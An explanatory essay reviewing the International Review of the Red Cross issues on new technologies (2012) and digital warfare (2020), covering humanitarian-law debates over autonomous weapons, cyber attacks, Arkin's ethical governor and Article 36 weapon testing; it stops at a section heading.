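# The International Review of the Red Cross issues on new technologies (2012) and digital warfare (2020)

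## The journal, its two technology issues and the law they discuss

The International Review of the Red Cross, which dates from 1869, is a peer-reviewed journal about law, policy and humanitarian work in armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes it with Cambridge University Press. The ICRC is a neutral organisation in Geneva that promotes the law of war and helps people caught up in war. Two of the journal's themed issues deal with the technology of war: no. 886, *New technologies and warfare* (2012), and no. 913, *Digital technologies and war* (dated 2020).

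Both issues contain articles on military uses of artificial intelligence and on autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The contributors, who include lawyers, a roboticist, a philosopher and a diplomat, disagreed about these weapons. Some wanted an outright ban, while others worked on how engineers and lawyers might test the weapons under the law as it stood. States are still debating much the same questions at the United Nations.

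The Review's Editorial Board, whose members come mostly from universities and humanitarian organisations, picks the theme of an issue and announces it in advance so that contributors can write for it. Manuscripts go through peer review, and the editor-in-chief makes the final decision. The editors also seek authors themselves, and for no. 886 they looked for a Chinese and an American view of cyber war.

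The journal's articles do not state ICRC policy. Both issues print a notice that articles reflect "the views of the author alone", and that readers may ascribe to the ICRC only texts bearing its signature. This is easy to forget because many of the authors work there. Droege (2012) wrote *Get off my cloud*, on cyber warfare, while she headed a unit of the ICRC's legal division, but according to a note on the first page, she wrote it in a personal capacity.

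The notice matters most for the two 2012 articles that call for a ban on autonomous weapons, by Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey, because the ICRC had not endorsed a ban when its journal published them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against such weapons. In its note *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*, the campaign counted both men among its members, along with two other contributors, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, and said that the ICRC was still considering its own position.

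### The rules in question

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state has the right to go to war. IHL also applies to weapons developed after states wrote it. The ICRC's *Cyber Warfare* cites the International Court of Justice, which held that the law applies to every kind of weapon, including "those of the future".

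Four of its rules come up repeatedly in the two issues. All four appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An artillery crew may shell an enemy barracks but not the school across the road.
- Proportionality: an attack on a lawful target is still forbidden if the civilian harm to be expected from it is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A commander who can destroy one ammunition lorry only by bringing down an occupied block of flats has to let the lorry go.
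- Precautions in attack: attackers must take all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, or at least to keep it as low as they can. If a munitions plant stands empty at night and the military gain is the same, they should strike it at night.
- Article 36 review: a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state considering a laser weapon, for instance, has to check whether it falls under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

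Proportionality is probably the hardest of these for a machine to apply. Before the attack, the attacker has to weigh civilian lives against military gain, which have no common unit, based on what he expects to happen. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about who could make that judgment, and when, if no person picks the target.

The ICRC's position paper of October 2025, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, gives a working definition of autonomous weapons as weapons that can pick out and strike one or more targets with no further human involvement after someone activates them. The weapon strikes when sensor information about its surroundings matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a certain kind of vehicle. The person who activates it therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly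 when and where the weapon will strike. The ICRC (2026) used the same definition when it again urged states to adopt binding prohibitions and restrictions.

That definition depends on what the user does not decide. It does not mention learning or intelligence, so quite simple devices can meet it. Some authors in the two issues had something far more sophisticated in mind, which explains part of their disagreement.

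### No. 886: dated 2012, out in 2013

The ICRC had publicly addressed the subject before the first of the two issues appeared. In September 2011 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, opened a meeting of IHL specialists in San Remo, Italy, and Philip Spoerri, its director for international law, closed it. Their speeches, published in no. 886 as *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012), covered cyber operations, remotely controlled weapons such as drones, and robots. Because both men spoke as ICRC officers, the speeches are the closest thing in the issue to an ICRC view.

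Kellenberger distinguished automated weapons from autonomous ones. Automated weapons, such as sentry guns and certain anti-vehicle mines, already existed. Soldiers put them in place, and the devices then detect a particular type of target and fire or detonate. An autonomous weapon, as he defined it, would learn or adapt its functioning as circumstances changed, and would need artificial intelligence capable of implementing IHL. Nobody had yet fielded one, and he called building one a "monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible". He was referring only to machines that learn or adapt. The sentry guns he classed as automated would fit the ICRC's present definition of an autonomous weapon system.

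He also had doubts about the simpler devices. He did not see how they would tell a civilian from a combatant, or a wounded soldier from one still able to fight, or how they could assess civilian losses to judge proportionality.

But Kellenberger also thought that robots and remotely controlled weapons might, in certain cases, cause less civilian harm than conventional ones, because whoever deploys them is at a safe distance and often has time to choose the target and the moment with care. He accepted that one could then argue that the rule on precautions requires a commander to consider using them. He wanted the legal, ethical and social questions to be addressed before such weapons are developed and deployed. Spoerri was not convinced that autonomous weapons would end accountability. He reasoned that somebody always switches the robot on, and that this person and their party to the conflict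 are responsible for the decision. He added that most weapons are lawful or unlawful depending on how people use them, but that some may turn out to be indiscriminate by nature, and states would have to ban those.

Vincent Bernard, then editor-in-chief, set out the scope of the issue in his editorial, "Science cannot be placed above its consequences". He found it difficult to define "new technologies" precisely and futile to fix a date after which a technology counts as new, so he identified three trends instead. The first was the growing automation of weapon systems. The second was progress in the precision, persistence and reach of weapons, with persistence including, for example, a drone's ability to stay over an area for a long time. The third was the capacity to achieve equal or larger effects with less physical force, as a cyber attack can.

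Bernard presented arguments for and against autonomous weapons. Some observers hoped that robots would respect the law better than soldiers do because they feel no fatigue, stress or hatred. But Bernard also quoted the writer Peter W. Singer, whose interview opens the issue, on the technical obstacle: to a computer, an 80-year-old woman in a wheelchair and a T-80 tank are both just zeros and ones. Bernard was firmer about responsibility, writing in the Review that people can delegate tasks to machines but not their legal and moral duty to follow the law. He extended that duty to the scientists who develop new weapons and the politicians and companies that commission them.

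No. 886 is dated "Summer 2012", but its contents went online one by one between 28 February and 24 June 2013, and Droege cites news reports from as late as March 2013. In the meantime the debate had become public. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013. An ICRC representative attended the campaign's first conference there, on 22 April, as an observer. Sharkey's article appeared seven weeks before that conference and Asaro's two months after it. Readers in 2013 would have read both as contributions to a campaign already under way.

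Elsewhere in the issue, Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson wrote about the engineering side of Article 36 reviews, and Hin-Yan Liu about the legal classification of autonomous and remote weapons. William Boothby covered remote attack, Stuart Casey-Maslen drone strikes, Hitoshi Nasu nanotechnology and Eve Massingham non-lethal weapons. Ben Clarke, Christian Rouffaer and François Sénéchaud asked why video games do not confront players with the dilemmas of real soldiers, and Joshua Lyons examined satellite images as evidence of war crimes. Brian Rappert, Moyes, Anna Crowe and Nash discussed how civil society shapes the rules on weapons. Herbert Lin, Droege and Li Zhang each wrote about cyber war.

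### No. 913: dated 2020, out in 2021

The 2020 issue is less about weapons than the 2012 issue. Rejali and Heiniger's editorial, *The Role of Digital Technologies in Humanitarian Law, Policy and Action*, gives two reasons for choosing the theme. The first is that digital tools were changing how aid organisations work, and the second is that armed forces were using them to fight. About two of the editorial's twenty-two pages cover means and methods of warfare.

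Most of Saman Rejali and Yannick Heiniger's examples come from relief work. Volunteers with tablets in eastern Congo and Rwanda used digital Red Cross messages to put separated relatives back in touch. But somebody had also compromised Syrian refugees' phones with malware, and humanitarians flying drones to map a disaster area may film people who never agreed to it. Rejali and Heiniger grouped the dangers under surveillance, the spread of false or hateful information, and the misuse of personal data. They saw trust as the theme connecting the articles, since relief workers depend on the confidence of the people they serve. Rejali was the issue's thematic editor and Heiniger had worked on the ICRC's digital transformation, but they too stated that the views were theirs and not the organisation's.

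The pandemic delayed the issue. Many of the women the editors had invited to write withdrew or declined, as was happening across academic publishing, and the Review extended its timetable to keep men from dominating the issue. The published issue had 0.82 female contributors for every male one. Some articles appeared online in autumn 2020, and the complete issue came out in March 2021.

Three of the 2020 issue's twelve themed articles come under the heading of artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. Nema Milaninia wrote on bias in machine learning, Frank Sauer on why states should regulate autonomy in weapons, and Amandeep Gill on what international forums can still do. Jo Burton wrote on digital cash aid, Theodora Gazi and Alexandros Gazis on crisis data, and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Kjersti Lohne on the investigation of sexual violence. Andrew Hoskins covered media, Ilia Siatitsa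 internet surveillance, and Michael Pizzi and two colleagues the use of AI in aid. The cyber section has articles by Laurent Gisel, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Knut Dörmann, by Zhixiong Huang and Yaohui Ying, and by Massimo Marelli, who wrote on the cyber security of aid organisations. The back of the issue contains two position papers, on artificial intelligence and on cyber operations, which do state the ICRC's own views.

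### Cyber warfare in both issues

The principle of distinction works best where soldiers and civilians use different things, but they mostly share computer networks. Lin (2012), in *Cyber conflict and international humanitarian law*, noted that a very large part of US military communications travels over private networks that mainly serve civilians, and that US bases run on the civilian power grid. Under many readings of the law, this makes both lawful targets. Lin, a scientist and policy analyst, left most of the legal questions open, including whether a state may strike back at a hospital's computers when its enemy attacks through them. Droege wrote that, on the prevailing view, even marginal military use makes an object a military objective, so an enemy could target a server on which 5 per cent of the data is military. The cables and routers along the way are also targets in cyberspace,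 whereas in the air only the aircraft is. She concluded that distinction held little promise for civilian networks and that their protection would have to come mostly from proportionality. Li Zhang, who directed an institute at a Beijing think tank, wrote in the Review that China regarded both principles as applying in cyberspace, but found the line between civilian and military networks hard to draw and wanted states to clarify or revise the rules. Droege cited this account alongside reports that China did not accept IHL in cyber war at all.

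The other dispute was over what counts as an attack, a term the Protocol defines as an act of violence and on which many of its protections depend. The American scholar Michael Schmitt at first required injury or physical damage. Dörmann, an ICRC lawyer, replied that the treaty's definition of a military objective also mentions "neutralization", so disabling an object is enough. Droege took a position close to Dörmann's, arguing that it makes no sense to call bombing one house an attack but not cutting the power to millions of people. She did not include mere interference with communication, such as blocking a television broadcast, which resembles radio jamming. Data was harder still, because the accepted notion of damage was physical, and Bernard had asked in his editorial whether information should now count as a civilian object. In *Twenty years on*, Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020)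 returned to both questions, which remained unsettled. They reported that cyber operations had by then become a reality of armed conflict, and they thought hospitals and other health services were particularly exposed. Huang and Ying, drawing on Chinese officials and scholars, raised a more practical difficulty. As Rejali and Heiniger summarise it, fighters are supposed to identify themselves with uniforms and distinguishing marks, but these are impractical or unworkable online. Huang and Ying would keep the principle of distinction but interpret it to suit cyberspace.

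## The 2012 case for banning autonomous weapons

Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey, who wrote the two articles in no. 886 that call for a ban, were campaigners as well as scholars. In September 2009 they had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann and Robert Sparrow, and its mission statement urged states to discuss prohibiting armed autonomous systems. Asaro was a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, and the note on the first page of his article identified him as ICRAC's vice-chair. Sharkey was a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Sharkey's note did not mention the group, but the Review ran his article under "Comments and opinions".

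Asaro and Sharkey wanted much the same treaty for different reasons. Sharkey's argument depends largely on his view that the machines would not work perfectly, but Asaro's main argument would hold even if they did.

### Asaro's argument from the law

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) starts from the "kill chain", which the US Air Force divides into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro calls a system autonomous if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not autonomous in this sense if a person picks the target and fires. The parts of a system can be in different places, so the definition also covers a computer that uses one drone's pictures to direct a missile launched from somewhere else.

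Asaro's definition is closer to the ICRC's present one than to Kellenberger's, which required a machine that learns or adapts. Asaro wrote that the weapons he wanted to ban did not yet exist, but some of the weapons he named as precursors, which included mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defence systems, seem to fit his definition. He expected negotiators to settle the borderline cases.

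His legal argument is that IHL presupposes human judgement. He took as his example the test for deciding when a civilian has joined the fighting and so lost protection from attack. Guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
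- Direct causation: the harm would follow from the act in a single causal step.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to help one side in the conflict at the expense of the other.

A shopkeeper who fires at looters may meet the first two conditions, but he fails the third because he is defending himself. An observer can tell this only by understanding what the shopkeeper is trying to do. Asaro contrasted such guidelines with the rules of chess, which a computer can apply without interpreting them. The facts that matter under IHL can also change within a day.

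This might show only that the programming is difficult. Asaro therefore distinguished whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well from whether it should make them at all. He argued that it should not, however well it performed. In his view, a killing is arbitrary, and so illegitimate, unless a responsible person has considered the life at stake and the reasons for taking it. Distinction and proportionality thus impose a duty to deliberate as well as a standard for the result. A general can delegate that duty to a private, who is also a responsible person, but nobody can delegate it to a machine. Asaro argued similarly that a program should not replace a judge even if it made fewer mistakes, because due process includes the right to appeal to human understanding.

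Asaro thought that having a person somewhere in the process was enough only if that person had training, information and time, and had to answer for the decision. He imagined a poorly trained operator who watches a list of targets scroll down a screen and presses a button to approve each one. Without time to think or enough information, he wrote, such a person "may be no better than an automaton". He also considered it unethical to design a system that makes hurried approval likely.

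Asaro's argument is weakest where it moves from what IHL presupposes to what it requires. The states that wrote the Geneva Conventions addressed human fighters because there were no others, which does not mean they forbade anything else. Asaro called the requirement implicit and wanted a treaty to spell it out. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) found the moral objection difficult to engage because people either accept its principle or do not. Asaro replied that the principle is already part of the law. For anyone who rejects his reading of the law, the objection rests on the moral principle alone, as Anderson and Waxman said.

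### Arkin's ethical governor

Both men were arguing against Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who thought that robots might one day obey IHL better than soldiers do. His 2013 essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, begins with the long record of atrocities by human troops. A robot need not protect itself, he argued, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it has found. It has no fear or anger, and it need not force new information to fit what it expects, a human failing that people blame for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If such robots spared civilians, he argued, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

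Arkin expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrowly defined situations where robots work alongside soldiers. He supported a moratorium on deployment but considered a ban premature and probably unenforceable.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, described the software he had in mind. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control system and its weapons and checks every proposed attack in order:

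1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the robot's orders require an attack, and holds fire if they do not.
4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to disable the target with the least civilian damage. The robot fires only if the expected damage is proportionate to the importance of the target.

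In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The control system proposes a strike. The governor blocks it because the cemetery is recorded as a cultural landmark, and reports the reason to the commander.

The simulation shows that the logic works once the software is given the facts, but a real robot would first have to establish that these people are soldiers and that this place is a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming accurate target identification, which was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Sharkey raised the same point as an objection: the governor relied entirely on information from systems that others had yet to develop. He went too far in adding that it had no inference engine, since it does apply logical rules to the facts it receives. Arkin and Sharkey agreed on the main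 point about the state of the technology but disagreed about how it would develop.

Asaro had two replies to the hope that robots would behave better than soldiers. First, remote control already takes soldiers out of danger and removes much of their fear, without automating the decision to fire. Second, if software ever became better than people at telling civilians from fighters, it could advise a person who still decides. The second reply is good when there is time to take advice, but weaker when an attack unfolds faster than anyone can react or the enemy has jammed the radio link. An operator whose software is nearly always right may also stop checking it and become the button-presser Asaro warned about.

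### What Sharkey thought robots lacked

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) listed three things that robots lacked and would need to respect the principle of distinction. The first was adequate sensing. Cameras and infrared sensors might show that something is a human being, but not whether that person is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. The second was a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. The third was the common sense and awareness of their surroundings that soldiers use to interpret what they see.

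His example of what machines could do was the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives onto the radar if the signal is not friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it does the least damage to civilians, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If an attack takes place near a school with 200 children in it, good software might find a bomb that kills fifty of them instead of all of them. The hard problem is whether to attack there at all. That depends on what the military gain is worth, and on whether the deaths would turn the local population against the attacker. Sharkey wanted accountable commanders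 to make that decision from experience.

The governor's fourth step mainly addresses the easy problem. It also compares the damage with the target's importance, but somebody has to supply a value for that importance, and choosing that value is much of the hard problem. In the Hoover Institution version of their essay, Anderson and Waxman conceded that proportionality has no accepted formula and is "at bottom a judgment rather than a calculus", but they still thought engineers should try to program it.

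Sharkey's third objection was that nobody could say who should answer for a robot's mistakes. It might be the commander who sent it, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved it, and any of them could claim that someone had tampered with the machine. Anderson and Waxman replied that trials are only one way to enforce the law, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would save civilians. Sharkey answered that more civilians would be at risk if nobody were accountable. Blame would be hard to divide among the people Sharkey listed, but states could settle part of that by law, for instance by making the commander responsible in every case.

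### A guilt function and a thermostat

Arkin's design also includes a running score that he called guilt. The score rises when an attack does more damage than the software predicted, or when operators criticise the robot's performance, and without an operator's override it cannot fall during a mission. As it rises, the software disables the most destructive weapons first. Past a set maximum the robot may not fire at all until people have reviewed what happened. Arkin wrote the rule like this:

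IF V(guilt) > Max(guilt) THEN P(l-ethical) = ø

V is the current score, and the last part means that the set of permitted lethal actions is now empty.

In one simulated mission, a drone bombs an enemy unit with no civilian harm predicted, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The software then calculates guilt as 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100. Each civilian killed counts for 1, civilian deaths beyond what the target justified carry a weight of 50, and excess damage to buildings carries a weight of 25. The factor of 0.75 is for a mission of medium importance. A more important mission would have a lower factor, so the same deaths would add less guilt. Arkin and colleagues picked these numbers arbitrarily and intended them only as a proof of concept.

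Sharkey compared Arkin's mechanism to a thermostat. If the owner of a care home let residents freeze to save money, and a court forced him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature, nobody would call the thermostat ethical. Arkin's variable is similarly a number that disables a weapon when it reaches a threshold, and Sharkey suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. He worried that words like "guilt" and "humane" would lead politicians and officers to believe that the machines could reason morally.

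Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not mean the robot feels anything, yet they also contend that a robot that strictly follows the laws of war exhibits compassion. Sharkey objected to that claim, and he was right that "compassion" is the wrong word. But a device that disarms a robot after a bad strike could still prevent a second one.

### Sharkey's forecasts in 2026

Sharkey thought machines might achieve some limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, "within the next fifty years". He suspected that human-level discrimination, with common sense, might be computationally intractable. He added in a footnote that some unforeseen event could change his mind.

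The fifty-year forecast was much too slow. By 2026 ordinary AI models can describe what is happening in a photograph, answer questions about it and explain their answers, which covers a good deal of what Sharkey meant by common sense. His point about definitions is also weaker now, because he assumed that a programmer would have to write down what a civilian is, and today's systems learn categories from examples. But machine learning makes it harder to predict what a weapon will do, as the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes.

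None of this shows that a weapon can reliably apply distinction in combat. An image of a man with a rifle may not show whether he is guarding his shop, and people in a war have good reason to deceive sensors. Sharkey noted that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. His broad claims about what computers cannot do have held up poorly. But success at describing photographs cannot settle his narrower claim, that nobody should rely on computers to tell fighters from civilians. That would take tests of actual targeting systems on people who hide, surrender or lie wounded.

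The hard proportionality problem has changed less. A current AI model can compare civilian deaths with military gain and give its reasons, but there is no agreed answer to check the comparison against.

Sharkey's case for a ban weakens as the technology improves. If machines are unacceptable because they cannot tell civilians from fighters, the objection no longer applies once they can. This reasoning supports a moratorium like the one Arkin accepted more than it supports a permanent ban. Asaro also made technical claims that now look dated, such as that no known system could draw insight from contradictory legal perspectives, but his principle does not depend on them.

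### Are these weapons inevitable?

Anderson and Waxman argued that autonomous weapons would certainly come, one small step at a time, and that this made a treaty unworkable and ethically questionable. They gave the example of a small armed robot that protects peacekeepers from snipers. At first it alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version it shoots unless the operator stops it. The enemy then learns to jam the robot's link to its operator, so the designers remove the link. Their longer essay, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, set this gradual change alongside the growing acceptance of self-driving vehicles and robots for elder care.

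Asaro rejected the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. Inventions look inevitable only in retrospect, he wrote, and states need not accept a weapon just because it exists. He considered the step-by-step argument an inverted slippery slope, which treats the end point as legitimate because no single step seemed too bad. He proposed a fixed rule that a person must be meaningfully involved in each decision about whether to use lethal force. The sniper robot breaks that rule in its second version, when the operator can only veto. Anderson and Waxman's example is a plausible account of how armies might gradually come to break the rule, but it gives no reason why a treaty could not establish it.

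Sharkey thought existing law would apply too late. A robot that locates people is not a weapon until someone arms it, so states may see no reason for an Article 36 review until the rest of the system is finished. By then, arming it may be a small addition. The Predator, for example, was an unarmed drone until the United States armed it in 2001. Sharkey wanted non-governmental organisations to push for a treaty, as they had with landmines and cluster munitions.

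Asaro also claimed that the vast majority of people opposed autonomy in lethal systems. The surveys collected by the ICRC all found more people against than in favour. In a 2011 survey, 81 per cent were against such weapons and 10 per cent in favour. In a 2015 survey of 1,000 people from 49 countries, 67 per cent wanted all types banned. A 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries found a smaller majority, with 56 per cent against and 24 per cent in favour. Opposition was lowest in India, at 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in China and 45 per cent in the United States.

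### The dispute over dignity

Asaro mentioned human dignity in his conclusion, but most of his argument is about judgement and arbitrary killing. Others made dignity central to their arguments. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that a machine that decides to use force against people reduces them to objects, to "zeros and ones" in its sights.

Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat and philosopher writing in a personal capacity on an ICRC-hosted blog, could not see how autonomous weapons violate human dignity in a way that other weapons do not. She argued that if dignity comes from our capacity to make our own choices, any weapon that kills us against our will violates it, whoever or whatever selects the target. If dignity comes instead from the high rank of human beings, death from an animal or a virus would also be an affront to it, which she found implausible.

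In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey supported a ban but agreed with part of this criticism. She accepted that autonomous weapons offend against dignity but thought other weapons do too, and that people disagree too much about what dignity means for it to justify a ban on its own. She found the argument from the technology's limits more convincing, above all that machines do not understand what people are doing or why. Progress in AI has since challenged that argument more than the one about dignity.

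Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, used dignity to argue against the ban. He imagined an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians, but the officer also has autonomous weapons that distinguish civilians from fighters very accurately. Kahn thought that respect for dignity permits the officer to send the machines, and requires it if capturing the position would prevent mass abuses. He thought the same would hold even if disciplined soldiers were available, as long as the machines were more accurate than those soldiers.

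Asaro's principle forbids this. He could reply that the machines should advise the soldiers instead, but in Kahn's first case the soldiers are the problem. Following the principle would then lead to more civilian deaths, and a defender of it has to say that upholding it justifies them. Kahn, however, stipulates that the weapons are accurate, which no army could take for granted.

The ICRC discussed the matter with outside experts in August 2017 and published its own conclusions in April 2018. It divided the ethical objections into those based on the limits of technology, for which it cited Noel Sharkey, and those that hold whatever the technology can do, for which it cited Asaro among others. Since nobody can predict technology well, it thought the second group might matter more for policy. It also went further than Spoerri had in 2011, when he reasoned that whoever switches the robot on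 is responsible. The ICRC now held that there must be a direct connection between people's reasons for activating a weapon and the results of the attack, and that it is not enough for them to have developed, deployed and activated it.

The ICRC's position is close to Asaro's but less strict. Asaro wanted a considered human decision in every use of lethal force, while the ICRC allowed some autonomy if the connection was close enough, but did not say how close. It was most concerned about weapons that target people directly, and said ethical objections might rule these out altogether.

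## Targeting software, biased data and human control, 2012 to 2020

In *New capabilities in warfare* (no. 886, 2012), Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson asked how armed forces could lawfully use weapons that find their own targets, and what lawyers must learn from engineers to carry out an Article 36 review. They left aside the question of a ban. Backstrom was an engineer who managed quality in the car industry, and Henderson was a legal officer in the Royal Australian Air Force, writing in a personal capacity. They wrote that a lawyer can review a sword by looking at it, but needs some knowledge of design and testing to review a guided weapon that can fire by itself.

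Backstrom and Henderson adopted Kellenberger's distinction between automated weapons and autonomous ones that learn or adapt. By that standard, a stake at the bottom of a pit is an automated weapon, since nobody has to "fire" it. They also described as automated some weapons that the ICRC would now class as autonomous, such as anti-vehicle mines that compare a passing vehicle with a catalogue of signatures before they explode.

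Such a mine may distinguish an army lorry from a civilian car and still kill the people in the car if they are driving beside the lorry. Backstrom and Henderson knew of no weapon that checked for civilians near its target before firing. They did not think this made the mines unlawful, but they thought commanders would have to keep the mines away from places where civilians were likely to be, or have a person monitor the mines.

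### One system, three ways to use it

To show what a learning system might look like, they imagined software that scans the battlefield for targets. Nobody programs it with a description of each target. It learns from the targets that people have approved in the past, and with time it gets better at discarding unlikely ones and seeing through camouflage. An army could use it in three ways:

1. The operator sees a simplified picture with likely targets marked, and can open the raw material behind it, such as images and recordings of intercepted calls. The operator decides whether to attack.
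2. The operator still decides but sees only processed results. A symbol for a vehicle might come with a 99 per cent probability that it carries one person, a 75 per cent match to the body of Colonel John Smith, who is on a target list, and a 90 per cent match to his voice.
3. The software decides whether to attack and controls the weapon.

Only the last of these is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. When an operator approves each attack, the software is a decision-support system, and armies now use such systems in war. An operator who sees only percentages may have little idea what he is approving. The screen does not show whether the body and voice matches are independent or rely on the same mislabelled file. If they were independent and each started from even odds, together they would make it about 96 per cent likely that the passenger was Smith. If both relied on the mislabelled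 file, the second match would add almost nothing.

An article in Just Security, an American online journal, took up this problem. Its author, who also wrote a later ICRC report on military decision-making, argued that a soldier must always be able to make the right decision whatever the AI's output, and so has to understand the uncertainties, assumptions and biases in it. This requires much more than keeping a person in the process. It probably rules out showing operators percentages unless they can also find out where the numbers came from.

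Backstrom and Henderson also thought the software might learn to judge proportionality as people do, from experience and correction in war games. If its judgement satisfied the instructors, the army could give it more autonomy. If not, it would be like a junior officer who never quite meets the standard. They cited Markus Wagner, a legal scholar who thought autonomous systems would never be able to comply with proportionality. The comparison with an officer is limited because instructors can ask an officer for his reasons and expect him to apply them to a new case. Software that agreed with its instructors in a hundred exercises might have picked up some feature of the exercises rather than learned to judge proportionality.

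### Putting a number on reasonable belief

How sure must an attacker be that a target is lawful? Backstrom and Henderson found several standards. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had asked what it was reasonable to believe, at least two states required "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement, and a handbook from San Remo required identification by sight or by certain technical means. A programmer would need a number, so they supposed that "reasonable belief" meant 95 per cent confidence. The software would then measure how closely a new object matched a profile built from past experience, and the programmer would have to allow for error in the sensors:

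required match = required confidence + measurement uncertainty

If the sensors are accurate to within 1 percentage point, the match must be at least 96 per cent (95 + 1). If they are accurate only to within 10 points, the match would have to be at least 105 per cent, which is impossible, so the weapon is not allowed to fire by itself. It could still alert an operator or direct other sensors to the spot.

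This is a useful way to make a weapon stop when its view of the target is too poor. But the calculation wrongly treats a 95 per cent match as a 95 per cent chance that the target is lawful. Suppose 1,000 lorries use a road and ten of them are military. Software that recognises 95 per cent of the military lorries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones will flag nine or ten military lorries and about fifty civilian ones, so more than four in five flagged lorries will be civilian. Backstrom and Henderson made the same mistake when they equated 95 per cent reliability with firing at an unlawful target one time in twenty. The real proportion depends on how many civilians are present, which varies by place and hour.

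Their first safeguard helps with this. A commander can restrict the software to a narrower set of targets than the law allows, namely objects that are military by nature, such as rocket launchers and mobile air defences. Few civilian objects resemble these, and the software does not have to work out, for example, whether an ambulance has lost its protection because the enemy is misusing it. Somebody has to keep reviewing the list of permitted targets as the conflict changes.

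The other safeguard was a person who oversees the weapon and can switch it off. Backstrom and Henderson insisted that this operator must contribute something, either by examining the data separately or by checking the area for civilians. Otherwise the operator would just be pressing a button, as Asaro warned. They also saw that too much data could overwhelm the operator, and sensibly suggested that the software should recommend firing only when the area is clear of non-military objects. If it detects any, it should show how the target could be hit but make no recommendation, so that the operator knows there is still a judgement to make.

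### What testing can establish

A weapon can meet its specification and still kill people it was not meant to kill. Backstrom and Henderson gave the example of an anti-vehicle mine set to explode under a load of 150 kilograms, which is intended to prevent a person from setting it off. But a 40-kilogram nine-year-old girl running downhill barefoot exerts a force equivalent to 167 kilograms, and a running man exerts 213. Engineers could test such a mine thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the error is in the load they were told to use.

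Backstrom and Henderson argued that lawyers should therefore be involved early and turn their legal concerns into requirements that engineers can measure. The engineers then need to run enough tests. By the usual statistical rule, a weapon has to pass about 300 trials without a failure before one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a hundred times. For less than once in a thousand, it takes about 3,000. Backstrom and Henderson warned against just running as many tests as the budget allows, since too small a test may only mislead. If a state cannot afford enough tests, it should restrict how its forces use the weapon until experience in the field provides the missing evidence. One way to gain that experience is to have a person approve every shot at first and compare the software's choices with what was really there.

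They acknowledged that this method has limits. They quoted a US Air Force study which found that engineers could test only a tiny fraction of the many situations that highly autonomous systems can meet, which made such systems "inherently unverifiable by today's methods". A manufacturer may also refuse to tell a state that buys a finished weapon how its software works.

Software that learns from examples was hypothetical in Backstrom and Henderson's article but is now the ordinary way to build recognition systems. This makes the difficulty worse, because engineers cannot read the rule the software has learned and check it against the law. Software that goes on learning after its Article 36 review is also no longer the software that the reviewers approved. The article's advice to keep testing weapons in service has therefore become more important, because a single review before purchase would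 miss most of what could go wrong.

### Liu on classification and responsibility

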